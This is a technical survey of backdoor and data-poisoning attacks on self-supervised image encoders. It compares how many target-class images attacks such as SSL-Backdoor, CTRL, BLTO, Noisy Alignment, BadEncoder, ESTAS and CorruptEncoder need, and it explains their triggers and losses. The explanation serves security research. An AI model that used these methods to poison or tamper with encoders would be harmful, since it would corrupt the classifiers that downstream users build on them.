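# Do Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Encoders Need Images of the Target Class?

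## How an encoder is backdoored and what data the attacker holds

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that other models can use in place of the raw pixels. Self-supervised learning trains encoders without human labels, so a laboratory can use whatever images it crawls from the web. Other people then download the encoder, or query it through an interface, and build their own classifiers on its features, often with only a small labelled dataset. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with the encoder so that classifiers later built on it assign any image carrying a certain pattern to a class of the attacker's choosing, while still classifying ordinary images correctly.

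Developers rarely inspect the images they scrape. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, cite SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images. They point out that inspecting that many images by hand would cost about as much as labelling them, and self-supervised learning is meant to avoid the cost of labelling.

Suppose an attacker has saved a few photographs of Rottweilers from the web. A laboratory is training an encoder on scraped images, and a pet insurer will later use that encoder to build a dog-breed classifier. The attacker wants the classifier to label any picture containing a small coloured square as "Rottweiler", whatever animal it shows. The square is the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and Rottweiler is the *target class*, the class the attacker wants assigned to images with the trigger. How the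 encoder learns determines what the saved photographs contribute to the attack and whether the attacker needs them.

### Contrastive learning

Most attacks of this kind target encoders trained by contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to produce similar features for two altered views of one image and dissimilar features for different images. For example, the training program might take an unlabelled photograph of a Rottweiler, cut two random crops out of it, resize them and distort their colours. One crop might show the dog's head and the other its flank and some grass. Training then adjusts the encoder until the two crops have similar feature vectors, far from those of crops of a bicycle or a beach.

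Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. Its loss for one pair of views is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where

- $N$ is the number of images in the current batch, so that there are $2N$ views;
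- $i$ and $j$ are the two views of the same image, and $k$ runs over all the views in the batch;
- $z_i$ is a vector that a small extra network computes from the encoder's features for view $i$ (training discards this extra network at the end and keeps the encoder);
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction;
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive constant that makes differences in similarity count for more when it is small;
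- $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 1 for every view except $i$ itself, so that no view enters a comparison with itself.

The fraction is large, and the loss small, when view $i$ resembles its partner more than it resembles the rest of the batch. With two images (four views) and a temperature of 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 to the partner and 0.1 to each of the two other views gives a loss of about 0.40. If the partner were no closer than the others, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10. Real batches are far larger. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images, so each pair was compared with 16,382 views of other images. Some related methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, pull the two views together without comparing them with other images. Backdoor researchers generally treat these methods as contrastive learning too.

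The formula does not refer to classes. It treats two views as "the same" only because they come from one image file, so training will tend to associate whatever an attacker can put into one file. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how far their attack depends on this by training without random cropping. The attack's success fell from 89.9 to 2 percent, but the resulting classifier's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 61.2 to 31.1 percent.

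### Naming a class without labels

The insurer passes its labelled dog photographs through the encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and collects the feature vectors. It then fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier has a set of weights for each breed, scores a feature vector against each set and picks the breed with the highest score. Sorting dog breeds is the *downstream task*. The attacker normally has no part in it. For example, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, assume that the attacker sees neither the downstream data nor how the classifier is trained.

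In ordinary supervised learning, an attacker can specify the target class with a label. They paste the trigger square on a picture of a poodle and label it "Rottweiler", and the model learns to associate the square with that class. Contrastive pre-training has no class labels. Carlini and Terzis explain that the attacker can only influence where an image lands in feature space and hope that someone else's classifier assigns the wanted class to that region. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of the field, also notes that these backdoors change the geometry of the features before any class boundaries are drawn.

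Encoders trained on pairs of images and captions are a partial exception, because a caption can contain the name of the class. Carlini and Terzis paired triggered images with captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, their attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time against classifiers that match an image to a sentence describing each class. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) exclude such attacks from their comparison in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, arguing that altering a caption amounts to altering a label, which makes the attacker's job easier.

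When the pre-training data consists of images alone, the attacker has to specify the target class with pictures instead of its name. A *reference sample* is an example of the target class that the attacker uses to decide where triggered images should land in feature space. In the running example, these are the saved Rottweiler photographs. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used such images to redirect particular clean pictures without any trigger, and the same reasoning applies to backdoors. If the encoder gives a triggered image nearly the same features as a reference sample, and the insurer's classifier assigns that sample to Rottweiler, it will probably assign the triggered image to Rottweiler as well.

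Both conditions can fail. Training may never bring the trigger and the reference samples together. Even if it does, the insurer's classifier may misclassify the attacker's photographs as Dobermanns, and then it will classify images with the trigger as Dobermanns too. The photographs therefore specify the target class only as well as the eventual classifier recognises them. Zhang and colleagues noticed a version of this second problem in their own attack, where the trigger could pull a reference sample's features away from the rest of its class.

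Making triggered images cluster is also different from making them cluster in the right place. In the encoders that Carlini and Terzis poisoned, two triggered images had a typical similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues found such clustering in image-only training too, even with attacks that seldom produced the intended class. They propose using it as a watermark to prove that someone trained on a given dataset. Clustering seems to be the easier part of the attack, and reference samples matter mainly for choosing where the cluster sits.

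A reference sample is in effect a labelled image, because the attacker knows its class even though the label isn't recorded anywhere. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) sort attackers by what they know. A dirty-label attacker knows the labels and changes them, a clean-label attacker knows them but changes only the images, and a no-label attacker has only images. A no-label attacker cannot target the Rottweiler class, because they don't know which images show Rottweilers.

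### What the attacker controls

Attackers can backdoor an encoder in two ways. In a *data poisoning attack*, the attacker adds or alters pre-training images but does not interfere with the training process. They might post doctored images on sites that crawlers visit, or offer a doctored copy of a public dataset for download. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, assumes that such an attacker knows the victim uses self-supervised learning but nothing else about the training.

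Some papers give the data poisoner more knowledge, but not necessarily more control. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) considers one attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training objective and another who has to train a substitute model on similar data. Neither attacker can change the victim's architecture, loss or settings, and neither has the true labels.

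In a *model-tampering attack*, the attacker changes the encoder's weights directly, which requires possession of the encoder. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two possible attackers, a dishonest provider who trained the encoder and a third party who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it. Either can adjust the weights until triggered images have features close to those of the reference samples, rather than relying on random crops to bring trigger and reference sample together. The attack also keeps the features of the reference samples near their original values, so that a downstream classifier should still recognise them, and does the same for ordinary images to avoid raising suspicion.

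Model tampering offers this precision only if the victim accepts an encoder from an untrustworthy source. Jia and colleagues state that restriction, and it also applies to *DSBA* (2026), a more recent model-tampering attack. If the insurer downloads its encoder straight from an honest laboratory, only data poisoning remains a threat. Names for the two routes vary. *FIDA* (2026), a study of encoders for faces, calls model tampering "model injection", and *DEFUSE*, where the attacker may run the whole pre-training, calls it "training manipulation".

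Both kinds of attacker usually also hold *shadow images*, which are unlabelled images of any class used to carry the trigger. Zhang and colleagues call them background images. They can show street scenes or kitchens, and the attacker need not know what is in them. Shadow images are easy to collect, whereas someone has to find and recognise every reference sample. Researchers therefore judge how demanding an attack is by the number of reference samples it needs.

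### How papers measure an attack

The *poisoning rate* is the share of the pre-training data that consists of the attacker's poisoned images. It does not measure how many reference samples the attacker holds, since one photograph can go into many poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues, for example, made 650 poisoned images from three references. The rate is also a poor guide to effort, because 0.5 percent means several hundred images in a typical academic experiment but would mean five million in a scrape of one billion. It is not settled how much the percentage matters, as opposed to the count. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned image-caption pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to three million pairs, while 75 pairs became somewhat less effective once the dataset passed a million.

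*Clean accuracy* is the downstream classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker wants the backdoor to leave it unchanged, because a drop might lead the insurer to discard the encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, clean accuracy was 60.8 percent with a clean encoder and 61.2 percent with a backdoored one.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class. It needs a baseline, since a classifier on a clean encoder sometimes picks the target class by mistake. Dai and colleagues put chance at around 10 percent with ten classes, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.4 percent on a 100-class task without any attack. The definition also assumes a target class. Wang and colleagues study an attacker who cannot choose one, so they run the attack first and then treat the class that receives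 the most triggered images as a "pseudo target class".

### Three kinds of overlap

Papers often say that the attacker needs no access to the downstream data. That claim can mean several things, so results that look alike may rest on different assumptions about the Rottweiler photographs.

| | What it means | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source overlap | The reference samples come from the same dataset as the downstream data | The attacker takes Rottweilers from the breed dataset that the insurer uses | The attacker takes them from unrelated websites |
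| Class overlap | The target class is among the classes of the downstream task | The insurer's classifier has a Rottweiler class | The classifier covers only terriers |
| Distribution shift | Two sets of images differ in style, resolution or content even where their classes match | The web photographs show dogs in parks, the insurer's are close portraits | Both sets are amateur snapshots of similar quality |

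If there is source overlap, the other two matters usually favour the attacker too. A picture filed under Rottweiler in the insurer's own dataset shows that the dataset has that class, and the picture probably looks like the others in it. But a picture can have either advantage without source overlap. A web photograph may closely match the insurer's portraits, or it may look nothing like them even though its class is on the insurer's list. We therefore cannot use an experiment with source overlap to determine how well the attack would work with pictures from elsewhere.

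Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could collect reference images from the Internet, but in their experiments they draw the three images at random from the test set of the downstream dataset. They keep these images out of the classifier's training data, but the classifier has still learned from others in the same collection. The experiments fairly test whether three images can be enough, but they are weak evidence about whether three images from the web would be.

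Class overlap is closer to a precondition. If the insurer's classifier covers only terriers, it cannot output "Rottweiler", so the ASR for that class is meaningless. Researchers sometimes fix the mismatch themselves. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a study of defences, added images of the target class from the pre-training data to downstream datasets that lacked it. This makes the ASR measurable, but a real attacker could not do the same to the insurer's dataset.

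A claim about distribution shift is incomplete unless both datasets being compared are identified. Jia and colleagues, for example, consider shadow images that do and do not follow the distribution of the pre-training data, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the reference samples resemble the downstream data. Class overlap, as defined above, is also separate from whether the scraped pre-training images already include ordinary Rottweilers.

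### Hundreds, a few or none

Published attacks give three answers to how many reference samples an attacker needs.

- Hundreds: Saha and colleagues put the trigger on about 650 images of the target class, half of all the images of that class in their pre-training data.
- A few: with three reference images, Zhang and colleagues reached success rates between 72 and 96 percent on four downstream tasks.
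- None: Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a group of similar unlabelled images, at the cost of not choosing the target class.

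## Attacks that use hundreds of target-class images

Contrastive learning uses no labels, so an attacker whose target class is "Rottweiler" cannot simply give a triggered poodle that label. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) plotted where triggered images fall in the feature space of supervised and contrastive models. In the supervised models, triggered images and clean target-class images formed separate clusters, and the classifier gave both the same label. In the contrastive encoders, the two groups overlapped. A contrastive attacker has to move triggered images into the region where Rottweilers already lie, so attackers usually put the trigger only on target-class images. Because a class covers a region of feature space rather than a single point, marking out that region would seem to take many Rottweiler images.

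Saha and colleagues tested a trigger that was not tied to a class by pasting it on about 6,500 randomly chosen images from ImageNet-100, a collection of roughly 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. The resulting classifier was 49.4 percent accurate on clean images and 41.7 percent on triggered ones. The trigger probably caused nearly half of that loss just by covering part of the picture, since a classifier on a clean encoder also lost almost four points. They did more damage with a fifth as many images when they put the trigger on 1,300 images of a single class, because those images all showed the same thing. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 33.7 percent, averaged over five target classes, and the classifier mislabeled them as the target class more often than as any other.

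Four data poisoning attacks build on this idea, and each uses the target-class images differently.

- SSL-Backdoor, the attack of Saha and colleagues, pastes a visible patch on them.
- CTRL, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, adds a faint frequency pattern to them.
- BLTO, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, optimises a trigger towards their features and then adds it to them.
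- Noisy Alignment, which Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, leaves them unmarked and pairs them with triggered shadow images.

The table lists the data each attack used and the results its authors reported. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 very small training images in ten classes. Ranges cover the contrastive methods the authors tried.

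| Attack | Pre-training data | Target-class images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | about 650 | 0.5% | 9% (MoCo v2) and 20% (BYOL), for Rottweiler |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 62–85% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | about 1,300 | 1% | 20–39% |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 85–95% |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 1,300 | 1% | 96–99.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | about 650 | 0.5% | 65–97% |
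| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | about 2,500 | 5% | 73–86% |

The percentages for SSL-Backdoor are converted from the false positives that Saha and colleagues count. Their final version lists 458 and 966 validation images wrongly labelled Rottweiler, out of 4,950 that show something else. (MoCo v2 is another widely used contrastive method.) The counts for CTRL are calculated from its poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues give a rate of 0.5 percent for both of their datasets, but 2,500 images are 5 percent of CIFAR-10. Those 2,500 images are half of one CIFAR-10 class, and 650 images are half of one ImageNet-100 class, so they probably held that share constant.

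In all four attacks, the attacker must know which images show the target class, except when choosing the shadow images in Noisy Alignment. The target-class images also come from similar sources. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who collects images from public sources, but their experiments take the 500 trucks and 1,300 nautiluses from the training sets themselves. Saha and colleagues alter images that are already in the pre-training data. Li and colleagues, in their comparison of supervised and contrastive attacks, assume a "small number" of target-class images from the same distribution as the training data. Chen and colleagues apparently also use images from the training distribution in their main experiments, since they test mismatched sources separately. The downstream classifier in these main experiments sorts the same classes that the encoder saw in pre-training, so the attacker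 benefits from overlap in both source and classes.

In a dataset with 100 equal classes, a poisoning rate of 1 percent equals the size of one class. The 1,300 nautilus images that BLTO uses are therefore nearly all the nautilus images in ImageNet-100.

### Marking the target-class images

Saha and colleagues first attributed SSL-Backdoor's success to random cropping. When two views were cropped from a Rottweiler image with the trigger patch, the patch might appear in only one, and training would then pull the patch's representation towards the dog's. They later dropped this explanation because, in controlled experiments, the attack failed when the trigger was visible in only one of the two views.

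In their revised account, the encoder can satisfy much of the training objective by learning to detect the patch, which looks almost the same in every view. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also learns it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. At test time, the patch is such a strong sign of the class that it outweighs the poodle underneath. Saha and colleagues predicted that the attack would fail on older self-supervised methods that do not pull two views together, and it did, with two such methods producing only a few dozen false positives on average.

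If this account is right, the target-class images give the trigger a context, which could be ambiguous if there are only a few images. If the patch appears only on one Rottweiler in one kitchen, the encoder might associate it with kitchens, whereas the dog is the main thing that stays the same across 650 photographs.

The early version of the paper has the most direct evidence that more images help the attack. With the trigger on all 1,300 images of the target class, a MoCo v2 encoder produced an average of 2,383 false positives, or 48 percent of the images from other classes. With the trigger on half of them, the average fell to 571, or 12 percent. The drop depended heavily on the class. The count fell from 4,024 to 615 for laptops, but only from 1,298 to 713 for pirate ships.

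However, this comparison changes more than the number of reference images. Halving the poisoned images also leaves 650 clean Rottweilers in the pre-training data, so the encoder trains on many images of the dog without the patch. The fall could come from fewer distinct Rottweilers, fewer poisoned images or more clean counterexamples, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

CTRL addresses a practical weakness of the patch, which is that random crops often cut it off. Its frequency pattern spreads over the whole image, so nearly every crop keeps some of it. Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the features of a triggered image are a mixture:

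$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

where

- $x$ is a target-class image and $r$ is the trigger;
- $x \oplus r$ is the image with the trigger added;
- $f$ is the encoder;
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mixture.

Contrastive training raises the similarity between two views of this image. Multiplying out that similarity gives one term that compares the dog with itself, one that compares the trigger with itself, and a cross term:

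$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

where the plus sign marks the second view. The first two terms soon reach their maximum. After that, training can only increase the similarity by moving the trigger's features towards the dog's, which is what the attacker wants.

In the same model, when someone adds the trigger to a poodle, the poodle makes up $1-\alpha$ of the mixture, and only the trigger's share, $\alpha$, points towards Rottweilers. Li and colleagues derive a lower bound of $\alpha - \epsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$ on the expected similarity between the triggered poodle and a real Rottweiler, where $\epsilon$ measures how imperfectly the encoder matches two views of one image. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$, rises to about 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$, and falls back to 0.40 by $\alpha = 0.9$. A weak trigger has too little influence,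 while a very strong one overwhelms the dog's features during training, so the encoder learns little association between the two. Attack success followed the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 measurements, climbing to 100 percent and then dropping to zero as they strengthened the trigger.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, or from 50 to 500 target-class images, increased the attack's success rate by about 61 percentage points. At 0.5 percent, the attack succeeded nearly half the time. That rate is 250 of the 50,000 training images, though Li and colleagues give the number as 100. The 99 percent success rate in their abstract requires a much stronger trigger at test time than the one in the poisoned images. The table shows the lower rates from their main experiments.

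### Optimising a trigger towards the target class

Sun and colleagues identify a different obstacle. Contrastive learning also pushes the representations of different images apart, and it treats 500 truck images with the trigger as 500 different images. This loosens the cluster that the attacker is trying to form around the trigger and the class. A fixed patch or pattern does nothing to prevent it.

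BLTO tries to find a trigger that survives the victim's training. The attacker simulates this training by training a stand-in encoder on poisoned data, then adjusts a small network that generates the trigger so that triggered images of any class land close to the reference samples in the stand-in's feature space. The attacker alternates between these two steps and occasionally restarts the stand-in from scratch, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a trigger that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

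In this procedure, the attacker optimises the trigger towards the target-class images, then adds the finished trigger to those same images to get it into the victim's dataset. Some of the images' content ends up in the trigger. When Sun and colleagues isolated the trigger for the nautilus class, they found patterns resembling tentacles. They argue that such a trigger is hard to crop or blur away, and that it varies from image to image, so the spreading effect penalises it less. Chen and colleagues object that it also partly works on clean encoders.

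Both steps were necessary. In this test on CIFAR-10, the full method succeeded in 85 to 97 percent of cases, depending on how the victim trained the encoder. Without the simulated victim, it succeeded in 17 to 72 percent.

### Suppressing the image under the trigger

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier poisoning attacks often fail because the features of the underlying image dominate. When a trigger is added to a picture of a panda, the encoder recognises the trigger, but the panda's features outweigh it. In the CTRL model above, these features correspond to the share of $1-\alpha$ that the underlying image keeps.

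They begin with the objective of BadEncoder, the model-tampering attack that matches triggered shadow images to reference samples. Let $u$ be the feature vector of a reference sample, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the feature vector of a triggered shadow image. Any such $v$ splits into two parts:

$$v = (v \cdot u)\,u + v_\perp$$

The first part lies along the reference direction. Its length, $v \cdot u$, measures how much of the triggered image's feature vector points towards "Rottweiler". The remainder, $v_\perp$, is at right angles to $u$ and holds everything else, including the panda and the bamboo behind it. The cosine similarity that the attacker wants to raise is then

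$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{v \cdot u}{\sqrt{(v \cdot u)^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

If the part along $u$ has length 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. The attacker can raise it to 0.95 by lengthening the first part from 0.6 to 2.4 or by shrinking the remainder from 0.8 to 0.2, because the similarity depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Chen and colleagues call the first method alignment and the second noise compression, and they claim that earlier data poisoning attacks used only alignment.

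The split is an identity, true of any two vectors, so it cannot by itself show that earlier attacks neglected something. If the features all have length 1, as is common in contrastive training, the two routes are the same, because a longer part along $u$ means a shorter remainder. The formula is more useful for asking which images carry the trigger during training. In SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, only Rottweilers do, so the encoder can satisfy the training objective without learning to ignore a panda when the trigger is present, which the attacker needs it to do at test time.

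Noisy Alignment trains the encoder to ignore what else is in an image that contains the trigger. Each poisoned image combines a clean reference sample with a triggered shadow image. When one random crop shows the Rottweiler and the other shows the triggered panda, the encoder can make the two views match only by disregarding the panda, which shrinks $v_\perp$ in the formula.

Two results support the explanation. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker inserts these pairs directly into the victim's training batches, so that success no longer depends on lucky crops. Its success rate was 96 to 99 percent on ImageNet-100, about as high as BadEncoder's, and the features of triggered images collapsed towards the reference direction during training, as the theory predicts. They also compared SSL-Backdoor with Noisy Alignment under the same conditions, using about 650 poisoned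 images each. Noisy Alignment raised the success rate from 51 to 97 percent with SimSiam but only from 70 to 71 percent with BYOL, so compression may matter much less for some training methods than for others.

### Variety among the images

By default, Chen and colleagues use equal numbers of reference samples, shadow images and poisoned images. When they varied the size of each set on CIFAR-10, success levelled off at around 1,000 reference samples and around 200 shadow images. The attack therefore needed more reference samples, which the attacker must find and recognise, than shadow images. Among the four attacks, this is the best evidence that many target-class images are needed, because the experiment varied the reference samples separately from the shadow images.

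Variety could plausibly help in both the reference samples and the shadow images. A single reference sample has features of its own as well as features of its class. If the attacker's only Rottweiler is lying on a red sofa, $u$ points partly towards red sofas, and a triggered image that matches $u$ closely may still miss the region that the downstream classifier assigns to Rottweilers. With many reference samples, the direction that best matches all of them is their average, in which backgrounds such as sofas and lawns tend to cancel out and the dog's features remain. If the trigger always appears on the same shadow image, say a panda, the encoder could learn to respond to the combination of trigger and panda. With 200 unrelated shadow images, the trigger is the only thing they share, so the encoder has to suppress the rest.

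Averaging probably does not explain the whole curve, though. If the peculiarities of each photograph are independent, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs. A hundred photographs would reduce it to a tenth, so most of the benefit should come well before 1,000. An encoder trained repeatedly on the same few dogs may also learn to connect the trigger with those particular dogs. Chen and colleagues do not test either explanation.

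An experiment with CTRL only partly supports the argument for variety. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which target-class images to poison. They picked images at random, picked those closest to the centre of the class in feature space, or grouped the class into clusters and took one image from each to spread the selection as widely as possible. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time with random selection, 57 percent with central images and 31 percent with the spread selection. Random selection also came first with BYOL and SimSiam. Central images did worse than random ones, as the argument for variety predicts, but the spread selection did worse still in two of the three cases. Perhaps it contains too many odd images that don't represent most of the class. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, no method won consistently. It is unclear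 how much choice the methods had there, since 1 percent of the training set is 500 images, the size of a whole class.

### Do these methods need hundreds, or does the problem?

In SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO, every poisoned image is a picture of the target class. If that class is Rottweilers, an attacker who wants 650 poisoned images without reusing a photograph needs 650 different photographs of Rottweilers. Lowering the poisoning rate therefore reduces both the number of poisoned images and the number of reference samples, so the experiments described above can't show which reduction makes success fall. A better test would make all 650 poisoned images from a handful of Rottweiler photographs. CTRL's theory doesn't answer the question either, because its derivation covers one target-class image at a time and has no term for the number of such images.

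Even with hundreds of target-class images, an attack's success can depend heavily on the trigger. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO on CIFAR-10 with 500 images of trucks, the target class. The attack succeeded 91 percent of the time against SimCLR. When they left out the step that optimises the trigger but used the same number of images, it succeeded about 12 percent of the time, barely above the 10 percent expected by chance.

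The plateau in Noisy Alignment is harder to dismiss, but it marks the point where extra reference samples stop helping, and an attacker may be satisfied with the results from far fewer. It also comes from one dataset of very small images. On ImageNet-100, the same attack reached 97 percent against SimSiam with about 650 reference samples, so 1,000 is not a general threshold. Because Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on shadow images, its design also allows an attacker to reuse one Rottweiler photo in many poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues had already built an attack that reuses reference images this way, and it needed only three.

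## Attacks that use a few target-class images

An attacker who has the encoder needs the fewest target-class images, sometimes only one. They set the training objective, so they can train the encoder to represent every triggered image like a single photograph of a Rottweiler, rather than use hundreds of photographs to associate the trigger with the breed. A data poisoner cannot set the objective, but can prepare images that make the victim's own training have a similar effect. In both cases, the downstream classifier may misclassify the few photographs the attacker has, a risk that a larger set would partly average out.

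### Changing the encoder directly

BadEncoder, the model-tampering attack of Jia and colleagues, pulls triggered shadow images towards the reference sample while preserving the features of the reference sample and of clean shadow images. For one shadow image and one reference sample, its loss has one term for each of these three aims:

$$L = -s\big(f'(x \oplus r),\, f'(q)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(q),\, f(q)\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

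where

- $f$ is the clean encoder and $f'$ is the altered one;
- $x$ is a shadow image, and $x \oplus r$ is the same image with the trigger added;
- $q$ is the reference sample;
- $s$ is cosine similarity;
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the last two aims, and both equal 1 in the main experiments.

The attacker averages this loss over all the shadow images, comparing each one with the same reference sample. The main experiments use 50,000 shadow images, so one photograph of the target class yields 50,000 training examples.

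Jia and colleagues tested each term by removing it. Their target class was "truck" in STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The full attack succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. Without the term that matches triggered images to the reference sample, it succeeded 9.5 percent of the time, about as often as with a clean encoder. Without the term that holds the reference sample in place, it succeeded 59.2 percent of the time. Removing the term for clean shadow images lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 76 to 50 percent, as expected, but it also lowered the attack's success rate to 9.1 percent. Jia and colleagues explain that the weakened classifier misclassified the reference sample. The attack therefore depends on the victim's classifier being accurate.

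With one reference sample per task, BadEncoder succeeded 95.0 to 99.7 percent of the time across six combinations of pre-training and downstream data. Jia and colleagues also backdoored two large published encoders: CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and an encoder that Google trained on ImageNet. The attack again used one reference sample per task and succeeded at least 98.9 percent of the time on every task.

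However, Jia and colleagues assume in these experiments that the classifier recognises the reference sample. When they tried three photographs of trucks separately, the success rates were 99.7, 11.6 and 0.2 percent, and the classifier recognised only the truck that gave the highest rate. Using all three together gave 99.2 percent. They conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one of the photographs.

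An attacker with a single photograph of a truck may not know whether it is a good reference sample. They have the encoder, so they could check whether the photograph's features lie near those of other trucks, but that would take more photographs of trucks. An attack that uses one carefully chosen reference sample may therefore require the attacker to collect several.

### Making any one photograph work

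Xue and Lou (2022), in *ESTAS*, tested BadEncoder with a single randomly chosen photograph as its only reference sample. They ran the attack ten times, each time with a different photograph of a tabby cat from ImageNet-100. The success rate was above 75 percent in two runs, 46 percent in one, and below 4 percent in the other seven. The average was 20.5 percent.

In the seven worst runs, the classifier assigned triggered images to a different kind of cat from the target. Xue and Lou suggest that the clean encoder doesn't separate similar cats well, so triggered images meant for one class can easily be classified as another. BadEncoder would preserve this weakness because it is designed to keep the reference sample where the clean encoder put it.

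Their own attack, ESTAS, averaged 97.5 percent on the same ten photographs, with a low of 92.7 percent. The attacker trains the encoder from scratch. At each step, they make three altered views of an ordinary image and train the encoder to match two of them in the usual way. They add the trigger to the third view and train the encoder to match it to a view of the reference sample. Because they add the trigger after cropping and recolouring, those steps cannot cut it off or distort it. Only someone who runs the training can add the trigger at that point, so ESTAS is closer to model tampering than to data poisoning, even though the attacker doesn't start from a clean encoder.

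Xue and Lou describe the reference sample as "unlabelled", but the attacker still has to recognise it as a tabby cat. Needing only one such image reduces the searching. Xue and Lou calculate that someone looking through ImageNet-100 in random order would check about 100 images to find one of a given class, but about 126,900, almost the whole dataset, to find the 1,270 they take earlier attacks to require. This comparison applies to an attacker who has only unsorted images. Someone who can type "Rottweiler" into a search engine would save much less effort.

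The ESTAS abstract claims a stable success rate above 99 percent, but the detailed results are somewhat lower. With one reference sample, ESTAS still averaged 98.5 percent with BYOL and 90.7 percent with MoCo v2 over ten target classes in ImageNet-100.

It is less clear why ESTAS is so much more stable than BadEncoder. Xue and Lou partly credit training the encoder from scratch, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. ESTAS matches the triggered view to the reference sample in both the encoder's features and the output of the small extra network that contrastive training uses. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, averaged over five target classes. When they matched only the encoder's features, as BadEncoder does, the average was 67.2 percent, and results ranged from 4.9 percent for birds to 98.8 percent for ships. They trained the encoder from scratch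 in both versions, so training from scratch cannot by itself make the attack stable.

### Using the victim's random crops

Liu and colleagues describe the data poisoner's task as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the victim trains an encoder on whatever data they have collected. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the poisoned images that bring the trigger closest to the reference samples in the trained encoder. To solve the outer problem directly, the attacker would have to calculate how changing each poisoned image changes the trained encoder, without knowing the victim's data or loss function.

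PoisonedEncoder avoids this calculation by combining a reference sample and the image the attacker wants misclassified into a single image. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each. The victim's training then makes the two views more similar, which approximately solves the attacker's problem.

Liu and colleagues also built a backdoor version, which replaces the picture to be misclassified with a shadow image containing the trigger. They used 50 photographs of airplanes as reference samples and made 500 poisoned images, so each photograph appeared about ten times. Over ten runs, the attack succeeded 96.5 percent of the time on STL-10. Fifty photographs is more than a few, but far fewer than the 500 or more used in most of the attacks described above.

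Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of target-class images to three with CorruptEncoder. They cut the object out of each reference photograph and pasted it, together with the trigger, into a different shadow image each time. With 650 poisoned images, each object appears more than 200 times. Cutting out the objects keeps the encoder from repeatedly seeing the trigger with the same three backgrounds.

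The attacks in the previous section left open whether an attacker needs hundreds of different target-class images or only hundreds of poisoned ones. CorruptEncoder shows that a few target-class images can be enough if the attacker puts them into hundreds of poisoned images. When Rottweiler was the target class, the attack succeeded 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for a clean encoder. However, Zhang and colleagues report averages over three trials, so their figures do not show how often the attack would fail because of an unlucky choice of three photographs.

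### Why the two crops must differ

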